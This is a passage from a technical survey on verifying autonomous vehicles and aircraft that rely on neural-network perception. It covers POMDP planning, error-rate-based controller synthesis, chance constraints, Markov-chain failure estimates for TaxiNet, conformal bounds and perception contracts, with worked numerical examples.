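Suppose the belief assigns probability 0.9 to a state in which climbing has a penalty of 10, and 0.1 to a state in which it has a penalty of 500. Descending has a penalty of 40 in both. Climbing is better in the more probable state, but its average penalty is 59, so the system advises the pilot to descend.

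This rule ignores the information an action would provide, because the table's costs are calculated as if the exact state will be known from the next step onwards. At a pedestrian crossing, it would rate waiting with the camera off as highly as waiting with it on. This weakness probably matters less in the air, where the sensors take new measurements every second whatever the advisory.

Kochenderfer and colleagues report that simulations with recorded radar data showed a significant improvement in safety over the existing system. Other researchers have examined the logic with formal tools. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, for example, von Essen and Giannakopoulou studied how far probabilistic verification could be applied to it. All such evidence depends on the models of sensors and pilots. An early version of the logic assumed that pilots always respond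 to alerts in the same way, and in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that deviations from this response can reduce safety. In *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stroeve, Blom and colleagues find that existing validation methods reflect sensor noise and pilot variability only to a limited extent. These difficulties arise even with sensors whose errors engineers can describe fairly well, and a neural network's errors are harder to describe.

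### A network as a map of regions

Yan and colleagues put the network itself into the model. Their neuro-symbolic POMDP has a continuous state, such as a car's position, and a neural-network classifier that gives each state one of a finite number of labels. The same state always receives the same label, so the classifier divides the state space into regions.

In the parking example, the car moves in a square four units wide. A network with one hidden layer of 14 neurons takes the car's two coordinates and labels its position as one of 16 grid cells. Each neuron uses the ReLU function, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. The boundaries between labels are therefore made of straight lines, and an algorithm can find them exactly by working backwards through the network's layers. The algorithm finds 62 polygons for the 16 labels, whereas a perfect network would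 have produced 16 squares. The differences are the network's errors, and the planner's map includes all of them.

When the network outputs a label, the correction step of the belief update only has to remove every state outside that label's polygons and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

To plan, the algorithm needs the value of each belief, meaning the largest expected total reward obtainable from it. A plan fixes the first action and the response to every label that might follow. Its expected reward depends on the starting state, and Yan and colleagues call this dependence an α-function. The value of a belief is the average for the best plan:

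*V*(*b*) = max over α of ∫ α(*s*) *b*(*s*) d*s*

With a continuous state, an α-function could have any shape, and a computer might be unable to store it. Yan and colleagues prove that in their model each one is constant on a finite number of regions. The proof requires the rewards to be constant on regions too, and the car's movements to preserve the division into regions. It also supplies a method for extending a plan by one action:

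1. Move each region as the action would move the car.
2. Cut the moved region along the network's label boundaries and along the edges of the existing α-functions.
3. Carry the cuts back to the starting region.
4. Overlay the cuts from every chance outcome and from the reward function.

All states in a resulting piece have the same reward, lead to the same labels and move to the same older pieces, so one number is enough to describe the whole piece.

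The number of plans is still a problem. In the parking example, the exact method can turn a single starting function into 5 functions after one round and 5³³, or about 10²³, after two.

### Closing in from above and below

Yan and colleagues therefore use an approximate algorithm, NS-HSVI (HSVI stands for heuristic search value iteration). It concentrates on the beliefs that can arise from one initial belief and keeps a lower and an upper bound on their value.

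The lower bound comes from plans already found, because the best plan is at least as good as any known plan. The upper bound comes from beliefs whose values the algorithm has already bounded from above. Because the value function is convex, the value of a mixture of two beliefs is at most the same mixture of their values. Upper bounds at known beliefs therefore limit the value of any mixture of those beliefs, and the algorithm adds a margin for a belief that is not an exact mixture.

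In each round, the algorithm picks the action with the highest upper bound, then the label with the largest remaining gap between the bounds, weighted by the label's probability. It repeats these choices for each later time step until the gap is small enough, then works backward through those steps, improving both bounds. Yan and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops, that the final gap at the initial belief is at most a chosen ε, and that the resulting policy is within ε of the best possible.

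The car earns 1,000 points for each step it spends in its parking space, and a discount factor of 0.8 makes each step's reward worth a fifth less than the one before. The upper bound starts at 5,000, the total for a car that is already parked. In several versions of the example, the final lower and upper bounds are about 2,047.999 and 2,048. The upper bound equals 5,000 × 0.8⁴, the reward for reaching the space after four moves and staying there.

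With a penalty of 1,000 for entering an obstacle, the optimal policy risked a collision because later parking rewards could outweigh the penalty. When the researchers raised the penalty to 5,000, every path they generated avoided the obstacle.

| Case | Network | Labels | Pieces stored in the α-functions | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 4 × 4 | 14 hidden neurons | 16 | 36,000 to 100,000 | 33 to 99 seconds |
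| Parking, 8 × 8, four obstacles | 15 hidden neurons | 64 | 0.55 to 1.4 million | 22 to 35 minutes |
| Aircraft | Nine networks, 16 hidden neurons each | 9 | 19,000 to 868,000 | 2 to 40 minutes |

Yan and colleagues compared NS-HSVI with SARSOP, a fast solver for POMDPs with a finite number of states, on the small car park without obstacles. They gave SARSOP only the positions that the car could reach from a few starting points within four or six moves. SARSOP was faster, but when the researchers shifted the starting points slightly, NS-HSVI's lower bounds were at least as good because it had calculated values for whole regions. SARSOP's result also depended heavily on how many moves the finite model included. Spreading the belief over a region instead of a few points was more robust still, though it usually made computation slower.

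### What the aircraft example leaves open

The aircraft example is a vertical collision-avoidance system whose networks imitate a table computed by dynamic programming, much as in ACAS X. Their inputs are the relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The label is an advisory, such as "do not climb", which the planner may follow or ignore. A near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and the policies that Yan and colleagues examined avoided one.

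The calculated values are weaker evidence than these paths. In seven of the eight reported instances, the gap between the bounds exceeds the stated accuracy of 0.1, reaching as much as 1.24. A gap of this size matters because the penalty of 1,000 is discounted by a factor of 0.75 per one-second step, so a penalty 20 seconds ahead counts for only about 3 points. A value near zero could therefore be consistent with a considerable probability of a distant collision. Yan and colleagues note that planning without a discount is much harder, and leave it to later work.

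The method's main restriction is that perception must be deterministic. Two visits to the same state always produce the same label, so fog, glare or dirt on the lens can change a label only if the state includes them. The parking network takes the car's true coordinates as input, while the taxiing network that Asaadi and colleagues studied takes 216,000 numbers per image. To put a camera into this model, an engineer would need a state that includes everything affecting the image, and a formula for computing the pixels from that state.

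The method also requires discrete labels, and its use of polygons limits which vehicles it can handle. The method would not work for a related system that gives horizontal advisories, because the equations of motion would bend the polygons' straight edges into curves. Yan and colleagues present the method as practical for small systems and propose approximate regions and probabilistic perception as next steps.

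### Sorting labels by how far to trust them

Error rates are easier to obtain than an exact map of errors. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that builds a controller from such rates. DeepDECS adds one or more automatic checks on the network's output, which run both during testing and in operation. One check passes if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. Another passes if no change to the input within a small, fixed distance would change the label.

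DeepDECS sorts the test data by check results and builds a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results. With one check there are two matrices, and with three there are eight.

In the main example, a mobile robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller moves on or waits and looks again. Calinescu and colleagues tested the network on 49,000 samples, of which 28,843 passed the confidence check. The first two columns of percentages below come from their counts. The last column comes from Bayes' rule, using their assumption that the robot is on a collision course in 25% of encounters.

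| Label and check | Share of collision courses | Share of clear courses | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear", passed | 3.2% | 57.9% | 1.8% |
| "Clear", failed | 6.3% | 19.8% | 9.6% |
| "Collision", failed | 49.6% | 19.5% | 46% |
| "Collision", passed | 41.0% | 2.9% | 82% |

After a "clear" label, a collision course is about five times as likely if the check failed as if it passed, so the controller can treat the two cases differently.

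To build the controller, an engineer first writes a Markov chain, a model of the robot's possible steps and their probabilities, as if perception were perfect. DeepDECS then uses the measured rates to replace the true situation in the controller's input with the label and check result. It leaves open the probabilities of waiting in each case. A search tries values for these probabilities, and a probabilistic model checker, which calculates exact probabilities in such a chain, evaluates each candidate controller. The robot must have a probability of at least 0.9 of completing its journey without a collision. Among the controllers that meet this requirement, DeepDECS keeps those that no other controller beats on both safety and travel time.

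The published rates and durations are enough to calculate three simple controllers for one waypoint, if another agent is nearby 80% of the time:

| The robot moves on | Probability of no collision | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 80% | 10.5 |
| After any "clear" label | 97.2% | 12.3 |
| Only after a "clear" label that passed the check | 98.8% | 14.0 |

The check cuts collisions by more than half, but the robot spends more time waiting.

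Calinescu and colleagues prove that if no controller with perfect perception meets the requirements, no controller using the network will either, so an engineer can find out early that a specification is impossible. They also prove that adding a check never makes the best available controllers worse. This second proof assumes exact probabilities. In practice, each added check doubles the number of matrices that must be estimated from the same test data.

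A DeepDECS controller acts on only the latest label and check results and does not maintain a belief. Earlier results would not help in the robot's model, because the model samples the other agent's course anew after every wait. A real agent, however, may still be on the same course, and the network may well make the same mistake again.

The second case study is a controller that keeps drivers attentive in cars with conditional automation, which drive themselves but may hand control back to the driver. Calinescu and colleagues evaluated both case studies in simulation.

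### A cap on the probability of failure

The robot's 90% requirement is a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of failure. A chance-constrained planner solves a problem of the form

maximise E[total reward] subject to Pr(failure) ≤ Δ

Engineers can take Δ directly from the safety target, and rewards only rank the policies that meet it.

The cap can apply to a whole journey or to each moment. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, define safety by a cap on the belief at every moment *t*:

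Σ *b*ₜ(*q*) ≤ λ, summed over all unsafe states *q*

A cap on the risk at each moment lets risk accumulate over a journey. If each of 1,000 independent moments carries a risk of 0.001, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. A cap on the average risk per journey can still allow high risk in some conditions. Suppose low sun blinds the camera at one crossing in 100, and 1% of crossings are occupied. A car that drives on when blinded, and otherwise never enters an occupied crossing, could meet an average target of one in 10,000 per crossing while taking a 1% risk each time low sun blinds the camera.

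Ahmadi and colleagues verify the cap rather than search for a policy. Using a method from control theory, they look for a function of the belief that decreases after every possible action and observation. If the function starts below a chosen level, it stays below that level, so the belief never leaves a known set. If every belief in that set satisfies the cap, the cap holds at all times. Their examples are advertisement scheduling and machine teaching, so how well the method works with vehicle perception is an open question.

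Requirements that combine constraints and objectives are also difficult for existing software. Calinescu and colleagues considered using a POMDP for DeepDECS, but the available model checkers could not find POMDP policies for such requirements.

A chance constraint limits only the probability that the planner calculates. With a cap of one in 10,000, the car at the pedestrian crossing drives on after three frames without a detection. If its detector cannot detect 5% of pedestrians, the actual risk is six times the cap, but the planner still reports that it has met the constraint.

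### How much can a wrong observation model cost?

If a model is only slightly wrong, the damage can be bounded mathematically. Suppose that in every state, the planner's observation model and the true one differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of observations. For a detector with two outputs, this distance is the difference between the two models' probabilities of a detection.

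In each step, the two models can be made to produce the same observation with a probability of at least 1 − ε. As long as the observations agree, the policy takes the same actions in both cases and the world develops in the same way. Over *n* steps, the probability of any disagreement is at most *n*ε, so

true probability of failure ≤ calculated probability + *n*ε

Suppose the planner assumes a miss rate of 10% and the true rate at night is 18%. Over two frames, the bound allows an extra failure probability of 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. If the models differ only at occupied crossings, which are 1% of all crossings, the bound tightens to 0.0016. For a car that drives on after two frames without a detection, the failure probability actually rises by about 0.0002, from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The bound is correct, but it is far too loose to support a target of one in 10,000. For a target of one in a million,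 engineers would have to know the observation probabilities to better than one part in a million, and ordinary testing cannot measure them that precisely.

Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman have proved a more refined bound, also based on total variation distance, for planners that save computing time by replacing a slow learned observation model with a faster one. Their result relates the faster model to the slower one, but does not address whether the slower model matches the real camera.

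### When the data no longer match

For all these planners, a policy that is optimal or safe in the model is optimal or safe in the world only if the observation model is right. Searching for the best policy requires the observation model to be even more accurate, because among many candidates the search tends to select those whose results the model overstates.

One remedy is to replace each estimated probability with an interval, as Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) do in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They note that some earlier work merely assumed that its perception models were conservative. If a detector misses 100 of 1,000 occupied crossings in tests, a 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 8% to 12%. A cautious planner would use 12% and stop after one frame without a detection. The interval accounts for chance variation in the test data,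 but not for weather absent from the data.

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) presents an algorithm that designs a controller together with a simple substitute for the perception network, using lane keeping as its example. The algorithm searches for failures by simulating the controller with the real network, uses each failure to correct the substitute, and then designs a new controller. The corrections are limited by the variety of situations that the simulator generates.

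In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan and Lin (2025) calculated how changed conditions would affect a DeepDECS-style robot. In the original test data, the robot's network recognised 95% of collision courses, and the model checker calculated a 93.5% probability of moving one step without a collision. In data from new conditions, the network recognised only 8% of collision courses. With the same controller, the calculated probability fell to 78.8%, which is lower than the 80% for a robot that ignored its network and always moved on.

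These figures also appear to contain a modelling error. The published parameters reproduce both results to the last digit if the model counts it as a collision when the robot waits for an approaching robot, looks again and finds it gone, which is harmless. Without that case, the probabilities would be 98.7% and 79.1%. This error makes the robot look less safe than it is, but the model checker would not catch an error that made it look safer either, because it takes the definition of a collision as given.

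Fan and Lin propose a self-adaptive version. It measures the network's accuracy on recent cases, retrains the network if accuracy falls below 90%, estimates new error rates and synthesises a new controller. A second copy of the system does this while the first continues to operate. They tested it in two simulated experiments that recorded about 150,000 steps of movement. They deliberately drew the initial training data from a tiny part of the range of possible encounters.

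| Method | Accuracy | Steps without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 69% and 71% | 78.6% and 82.5% |
| Random guessing | 50% in both | 81.2% and 84.1% |
| Self-adaptive version | 86% and 80% | 90.5% and 91.3% |

The unrepaired network was right more often than random guessing but led to more collisions. Accuracy counts a missed collision course and a false alarm equally, although only the first sends the robot into another robot's path.

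The repaired system met its 90% target on average, but it may have missed the target between a change in conditions and the next repair. The system also needs to find out afterwards which of its labels were wrong. A warehouse robot can learn this from minor collisions, and Calinescu and colleagues assume that their robot's collisions are not catastrophic, but a car at a pedestrian crossing can't rely on collisions to find its errors because one could kill someone.

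## Computing the failure probability of the whole loop

A planner with a model of its network's errors can calculate the risk of each policy as it searches. But often the controller already exists, and engineers want to know how often the complete system will fail. They cannot calculate this from the network's error rate alone, because the harm from an error depends on the rest of the loop.

Badithela and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a sidewalk and must stop at one particular spot if a pedestrian is there. The car can change its speed by only one unit per time step. The network labels a pedestrian correctly in 10 frames out of 15, as an object in 2 and as "empty" in 3. With a top speed of 1, the car can stop in a single step, so only the last label matters and the car stops correctly with a probability of 10/15, or 67%. With the same network, a car that starts at a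 speed of 10 has to slow down at each of ten steps. The controller also slows down for objects, so the car needs a "pedestrian" or "object" label at the first nine steps and a "pedestrian" label at the last. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently with a misplaced decimal point.)

### What a check on the network can prove

Software tools can prove some properties of a neural network. A typical proof shows that the output stays within a certain range, but only for images whose pixels each differ slightly from those of a given image. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. A limit on pixel changes wide enough to allow for this would be too loose to prove anything useful.

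A proof for every possible image would also need a formal specification, which perception networks lack, and Badithela and colleagues consider it unrealistic to specify human-level perception in terms of pixels. A requirement on the whole system, such as keeping 5 metres away from obstacles, is much easier to specify. Most methods for computing a failure probability therefore work with the machine's position, speed and heading instead of pixels.

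### TaxiNet

The main test case is TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. It has 24 layers, five of them convolutional.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three ranges of about 23 degrees each, which gives 15 states. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or points more than 35 degrees from it.

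### From measured errors to a chain

Probabilistic abstraction replaces the camera and the network with a table of measured frequencies:

1. Divide the machine's possible situations into a finite number of states, including a failure state that it cannot leave.
2. For each state *s*, run the network on images recorded in that state. Let α(*s*, *y*) be the share of those images for which the network outputs estimate *y*.
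3. For each estimate, work out the controller's command and the state to which that command takes the machine from *s*.
4. Add up the frequencies of all estimates that lead to the same next state:

*P*(*s*, *s′*) = Σ α(*s*, *y*), summed over every *y* that takes the machine from *s* to *s′*

5. Apply the table *P* once for each time step, and read off the probability of the failure state.

The result is a Markov chain. The size of the network makes no difference, because only its outputs enter the calculation.

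The failure probability can be calculated by hand for a taxiway model with three states and invented error rates. When the aircraft is at the centre, the network misreads its position in 10% of time steps, and the controller then steers it to an edge. When the aircraft is at an edge, a correct reading brings it back to the centre, but a misreading, which happens in 5% of time steps, takes it off the taxiway.

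| Time steps | Centre | Edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 9.05% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 89.2% | 8.96% | 1.85% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 8.76% | 4.07% |

Each row follows from the one before. For example, the probability of being at the centre after two steps is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.905. An aircraft that starts at the centre leaves the taxiway only after two misreadings in a row, so its risk is far below 10% per step, but it builds up to about 4.1% over ten steps. If the aircraft starts at an edge, the ten-step risk is 8.5%.

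### TaxiNet by day and in the dark

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied this method to TaxiNet in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They measured the network's errors on a set of images from Boeing, combined the resulting table of errors with models of the controller and the aircraft, and used a probabilistic model checker to compute the probability of failure. Their table did not distinguish between lighting conditions.

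Watson and colleagues refined the analysis by splitting the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet put the heading in the correct range for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Its heading errors on dark images also tended toward one side. Among dark images of an aircraft near the centreline and pointing roughly along it, TaxiNet got both position and heading right for 499, but for 621 it got the position right and the heading too far to that side. For bright images, the numbers were 964 and 44. A controller that repeatedly corrects for the same nonexistent heading error will steer the aircraft off course.

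Watson and colleagues then calculated the risk over two periods of 20 time steps each. The columns below differ in where the aircraft starts.

| Lighting in the two periods | Start on the centreline | Start on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled table for both | 30.7% | 39.9% |

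These are worst-case figures. The aircraft starts in the stated position with at least 90% probability, and the remaining probability falls on the most dangerous states. Some of the 3.0% may therefore come from dangerous starting states rather than later errors.

The pooled table gives a risk ten times too high for an aircraft in good light and little more than half the correct risk for one in the dark, because pooling is equivalent to letting the light change at random from one time step to the next. Pooling can also make the average risk look too low, because failure takes two misreadings in a row and both are more likely at night. If the misreading rates on the three-state taxiway are 2% at the centre and 1% at an edge by day, and 18% and 9% by night, they average to the original 10% and 5%. The ten-step risk is then 0.18% by day and 12% by night, an average of 6.1%, whereas the pooled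 chain gives 4.1%.

Even the lowest failure probability for TaxiNet, 3.0% in 40 steps, would be unacceptable for an airliner. Watson and colleagues advise treating the probabilities with caution because their models are highly simplified. The comparison between light and dark is probably more reliable than any single number.

### Combining scenarios

Watson and colleagues call a period under one condition a scenario. They summarise it with a list *b*, the probability of failure from each starting state, and a table *A*, the probability of surviving and ending in each other state. For two scenarios in sequence, the summary is

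(*A*₁*A*₂, *b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂)

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds on a laptop, after which engineers can evaluate any sequence of light and dark almost immediately.

If nobody knows the sequence of scenarios in advance, a further rule gives an upper limit on the failure probability. The engineer looks for a set of starting distributions from which every scenario has a failure probability of at most ε and leaves the surviving aircraft with a distribution in the same set. The risk over *k* scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)*ᵏ*. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01, which limits the risk to 63% over 100 scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, Watson and colleagues use an ε of 0.306, and the limit reaches 97% after ten scenarios. The rule is correct, but at these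 error rates it provides little assurance.

The second case is a simulated model race car that navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The scenarios are track segments. From a good start, the worst-case risk of failure is 6.9% over four right turns, 33.8% over four left turns, and zero over four straights. A designer could conclude that the car is better suited to clockwise tracks, or that its handling of left turns needs improvement. The calculation assumes that the controller always has the correct segment type.

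### Too few images and too few states

The Markov chain calculation uses measured frequencies as if they were exact. Suppose the 5% misreading rate at the edge of the three-state taxiway came from 5 errors in 100 images. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 1.6% to 11.3%, so the ten-step risk could be anywhere from 1.3% to 9.0%. Images from the edge are also likely to be scarce, because a well-controlled aircraft is rarely there.

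Coarse states cause a different error. Watson and colleagues assume that the network's error rates depend only on the lighting and the state, so the rates are the same everywhere within a band. They also treat an aircraft pointing 11 degrees away from the centreline as if it were pointing along it, although the aircraft drifts 1.9 metres sideways for every 10 metres it rolls.

Păsăreanu and colleagues had already calculated confidence intervals for TaxiNet's error rates, but, as Cleaveland and colleagues note, without allowing for differences within a state. Cleaveland and colleagues construct their intervals for the probability of detecting an obstacle so as to allow for both problems. A model checker then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that the intervals permit. The construction has three steps:

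1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. To have 95% confidence in all the intervals together, divide the permitted 5% error among the bins.
3. Fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance to all the data. Widen each interval at both ends by the amount that the curve changes within the bin.

Larger bins have narrower confidence intervals but need more widening in the third step, because the detection probability changes more between the near and far ends of the bin. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle in 90% of 1,000 test frames, spread evenly over all distances. With ten bins of 100 frames, each confidence interval runs from about 79% to 97%, compared with 32% to almost 100% for 100 bins of ten frames.

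Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true probability of safety lies between the two computed limits. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. They report that this assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theoretical study to later work.

In both case studies, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop more than 5 metres short of it. The car brakes only while its detector reports the obstacle. In one study, the researchers replaced the detector with random draws, using detection probabilities they had chosen, from 18% at 50 metres to 95% at 5 metres. The limits contained the actual probability of safety for every bin size but were far apart for large bins.

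The other study used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of YOLO11, a widely used object detector. To measure detection rates, the researchers drove towards the obstacle 500 times at 6 metres per second, collecting 181,000 frames. They then tested the whole system in 500 runs that started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The confidence interval for the resulting safety probability lay within the computed limits for every bin size. A model that used the measured rates without intervals never contained the true value, and a model without the third step contained it only for small bins.

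The agreement is good evidence that the intervals matter. But the confidence intervals require independent frames, and the 181,000 frames are far from independent because they came from 500 approaches to the same parked car. The widening in the third step may have compensated for this. The tested system also had a crash rate of 66%. Limits that correctly describe such an unsafe system may still be much too wide to show that a good system crashes less than once in a million approaches.

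### Errors that last

A Markov chain of this kind also treats successive errors as independent. On the three-state taxiway, this assumption is especially risky because the aircraft reaches an edge only through a misreading. If low sun in the camera caused that misreading, it will probably still be there at the next step and could cause another.

If the network misreads the edge half the time, instead of 5% of the time, straight after a misreading at the centre, the ten-step risk rises from 4.1% to about 36%. The original chain takes roughly 100 steps to reach that risk. As with the pedestrian detector, tests on separate images would not reveal the difference. Adding the sun's glare to the state would require images from every position with and without glare.

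In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues treat a whole run of the machine as one example, so they need no assumption about how errors within a run are correlated. They record many runs, divide the possible states into regions, such as stretches of road, and keep only the largest perception error in each region for each run. Conformal prediction, which sets a bound from ranked past errors, then gives each region a limit that a new run will exceed with only a small probability. These probabilities add up to 5%, so at least 95% of new runs should stay within every limit from start to finish.

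The next step is reachability analysis, which computes the sets of all states the machine could reach if each error took any value up to its limit. The true path stays inside these sets with at least 95% probability, so if the sets never touch a wall, the probability of hitting one is at most 5%.

Separate limits help because perception errors are often much larger in some places than in others. A single limit for all regions would have to allow for the largest errors, and the computed sets would quickly become too big to be informative. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions, using runs set aside for this purpose.

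One test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps and compared their method with an existing one whose error limits vary with time instead of position. The table gives the best time-based result and some of the others, with smaller sets being more informative.

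| Error limits | Total width of the sets | Test runs within the limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary with time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Two regions | 9.50 | 95.2% | 96 hours |
| Four regions | 5.25 | 95.2% | 111 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by a fifth but took five times as long, mainly because the software had to follow any set that crossed a boundary separately on each side. In the other test, a small race car with lidar took a corner, and the regions made little difference. In the best result, the car stayed at least 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 under the time-based limits.

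A 5% chance of leaving the computed sets is far above any aviation target. If the 5% is split equally among seven regions, each region needs at least 139 runs that pass through it. Lowering the total to one in a million would take about a million calibration examples, each of them a complete run.

The runs must also come from the controller that the machine will use in operation, so engineers who change the controller must record new runs. A table of errors for each state can still be used after such a change. For example, Cleaveland and colleagues measured detection rates at a constant speed and used them to predict what would happen when the car braked. To do this, they had to assume that the chance of an error in a given state doesn't depend on earlier errors.

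### Modelling the image itself

Other methods do include the image. Engineers build a mathematical model that turns each state into an image, then calculate the consequences for a whole range of states at once.

Estornell and colleagues build the picture from separate parts. One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated pendulum with two linked arms. When an arm swings, its pixels rotate, and the second arm also shifts with the end of the first. The calculation runs as follows:

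1. Choose a range of states, such as an arm angle between 40 and 45 degrees.
2. For every pixel of each part, calculate a lower and an upper limit on its value over that range.
3. Combine the parts into limits for the complete image.
4. Calculate the range of commands that the network could give for any image within those limits.
5. Calculate the range of states that could follow, and use it as the start of the next step.

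The result requires no test images and has no error probability. It holds for every state in the starting range, provided the picture and the equations of motion are correct.

Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three simple control problems with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The computed sets were useful for several time steps but became looser as errors in the limits accumulated, most noticeably for Acrobot's second arm. Calculating the limits for the largest images took between 4 and 26 seconds per step. The method requires a scene that engineers can break down into moving parts. Shadows, rain and worn paint on a taxiway would be difficult to describe as rotations and shifts of known parts. Estornell and colleagues also acknowledge that real-world use would require further evidence that the simulation matches reality.

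A generative model, which is a neural network that has learned to produce realistic images, can handle more complicated scenes. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Katz, Corso and colleagues use one to turn a few numbers into a plausible camera image. Joining this generator to the control network gives a larger network with only a few inputs, which existing tools can analyse. However, Estornell and colleagues point out that the generator may be unable to produce some images that a real camera would record. A proof for the joined network covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it probably doesn't cover wet taxiways if the generator learned from pictures of dry ones.

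A table of measured errors gives a weaker mathematical guarantee than these proofs, but it reflects the real camera more closely, as long as the images come from that camera. For a machine that works outdoors, this seems more valuable than a stronger guarantee, because nobody has a complete model of what a taxiway can look like, even though engineers can photograph one.

### Conditions missing from the data

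Like calibration, a computed failure probability holds only for conditions that the data represent. Watson and colleagues can combine bright and dark periods in any order, but an expert must first list the conditions and supply images for each. Their chains switch abruptly between conditions, and Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work.

Geng and colleagues present the blurred images in Mountain Car as a test under changed conditions. The network was trained on sharp images, but the runs used to set the error limits had the same blur as the test runs, so the limits already reflected the change. The experiment is evidence that the method can bound a network's errors in conditions it was not trained for, but it does not test what happens if the blur appears only after engineers have set the limits.

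The TaxiNet results illustrate how much a missing condition can matter. If Boeing's images had all been bright, the calculation for a centred start would have given a risk of at most 3.0% over 40 steps. For an aircraft that went from light into darkness halfway through, the worst-case risk is 32.3%.

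## Stating what perception must guarantee

The calculations so far derive the risk for the whole machine from a network's measured errors. A developer who has not yet trained or chosen a network needs instead to start from an acceptable risk and work out which errors the network may make.

Most components have a specification that states what they must guarantee, such as a maximum error for an altimeter. A similar specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which nobody can do. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) consider it impossible to characterise formally even the images that a camera could record in one given situation, so they leave pixels out of the specification. However complicated a perception network is, it outputs an estimate of a physical quantity, such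 as a car's position in its lane, and engineers can specify how far that estimate may be from the true value.

### Accuracy, robustness and sufficiency

Local robustness means that small pixel changes leave a network's output the same or nearly the same. It rules out some deliberate attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, since a detector that outputs "clear" for every image is perfectly robust.

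Accuracy compares outputs with the truth but counts all errors equally. The network on the three-state taxiway misreads 10% of images at the centre and 5% at an edge. In 1,000 runs of ten steps each, it makes about 902 errors at the centre and 41 at an edge, and each of those 41 takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The table compares the original network with three variants.

| Error rate at the centre | Error rate at an edge | Correct readings | Ten-step risk |
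|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 95.0% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 94.4% | 8.4% |

Halving the error rate at the centre removes about 430 errors, while halving it at an edge removes only about 20, but either change cuts the risk by about half. The network in the last row is more accurate than the original but has twice the risk.

Safe control requires sufficiency, meaning that the controller and the vehicle can tolerate the network's errors. Sufficiency therefore depends on the whole control loop, so the same network can be good enough for one controller but not for another.

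### Putting a price on each error

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate what each error costs. They treat perception errors as the actions in a Markov decision process. If the network makes error ε in state *s*, the controller *g* acts on *s* + ε, and the machine moves accordingly:

*T*(*s′* | *s*, ε) = *T*(*s′* | *s*, *g*(*s* + ε))

Each dangerous outcome carries a penalty, which might, for example, rise the closer two aircraft pass. Dynamic programming then gives the risk ρ(*s*, ε), the expected total penalty if the network makes error ε in state *s* and its usual errors afterwards.

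With ten steps left on the taxiway, a correct reading leaves the aircraft with a remaining risk of 3.6%, whether it is at the centre or at an edge. A misreading at the centre moves it to an edge and raises the risk to 8.0%, an increase of 4.4 percentage points. A misreading at an edge raises the risk to 100%, an increase of 96.4 points. An error at an edge therefore adds about 22 times as much risk as one at the centre, which is why removing so few edge errors has such a large effect.

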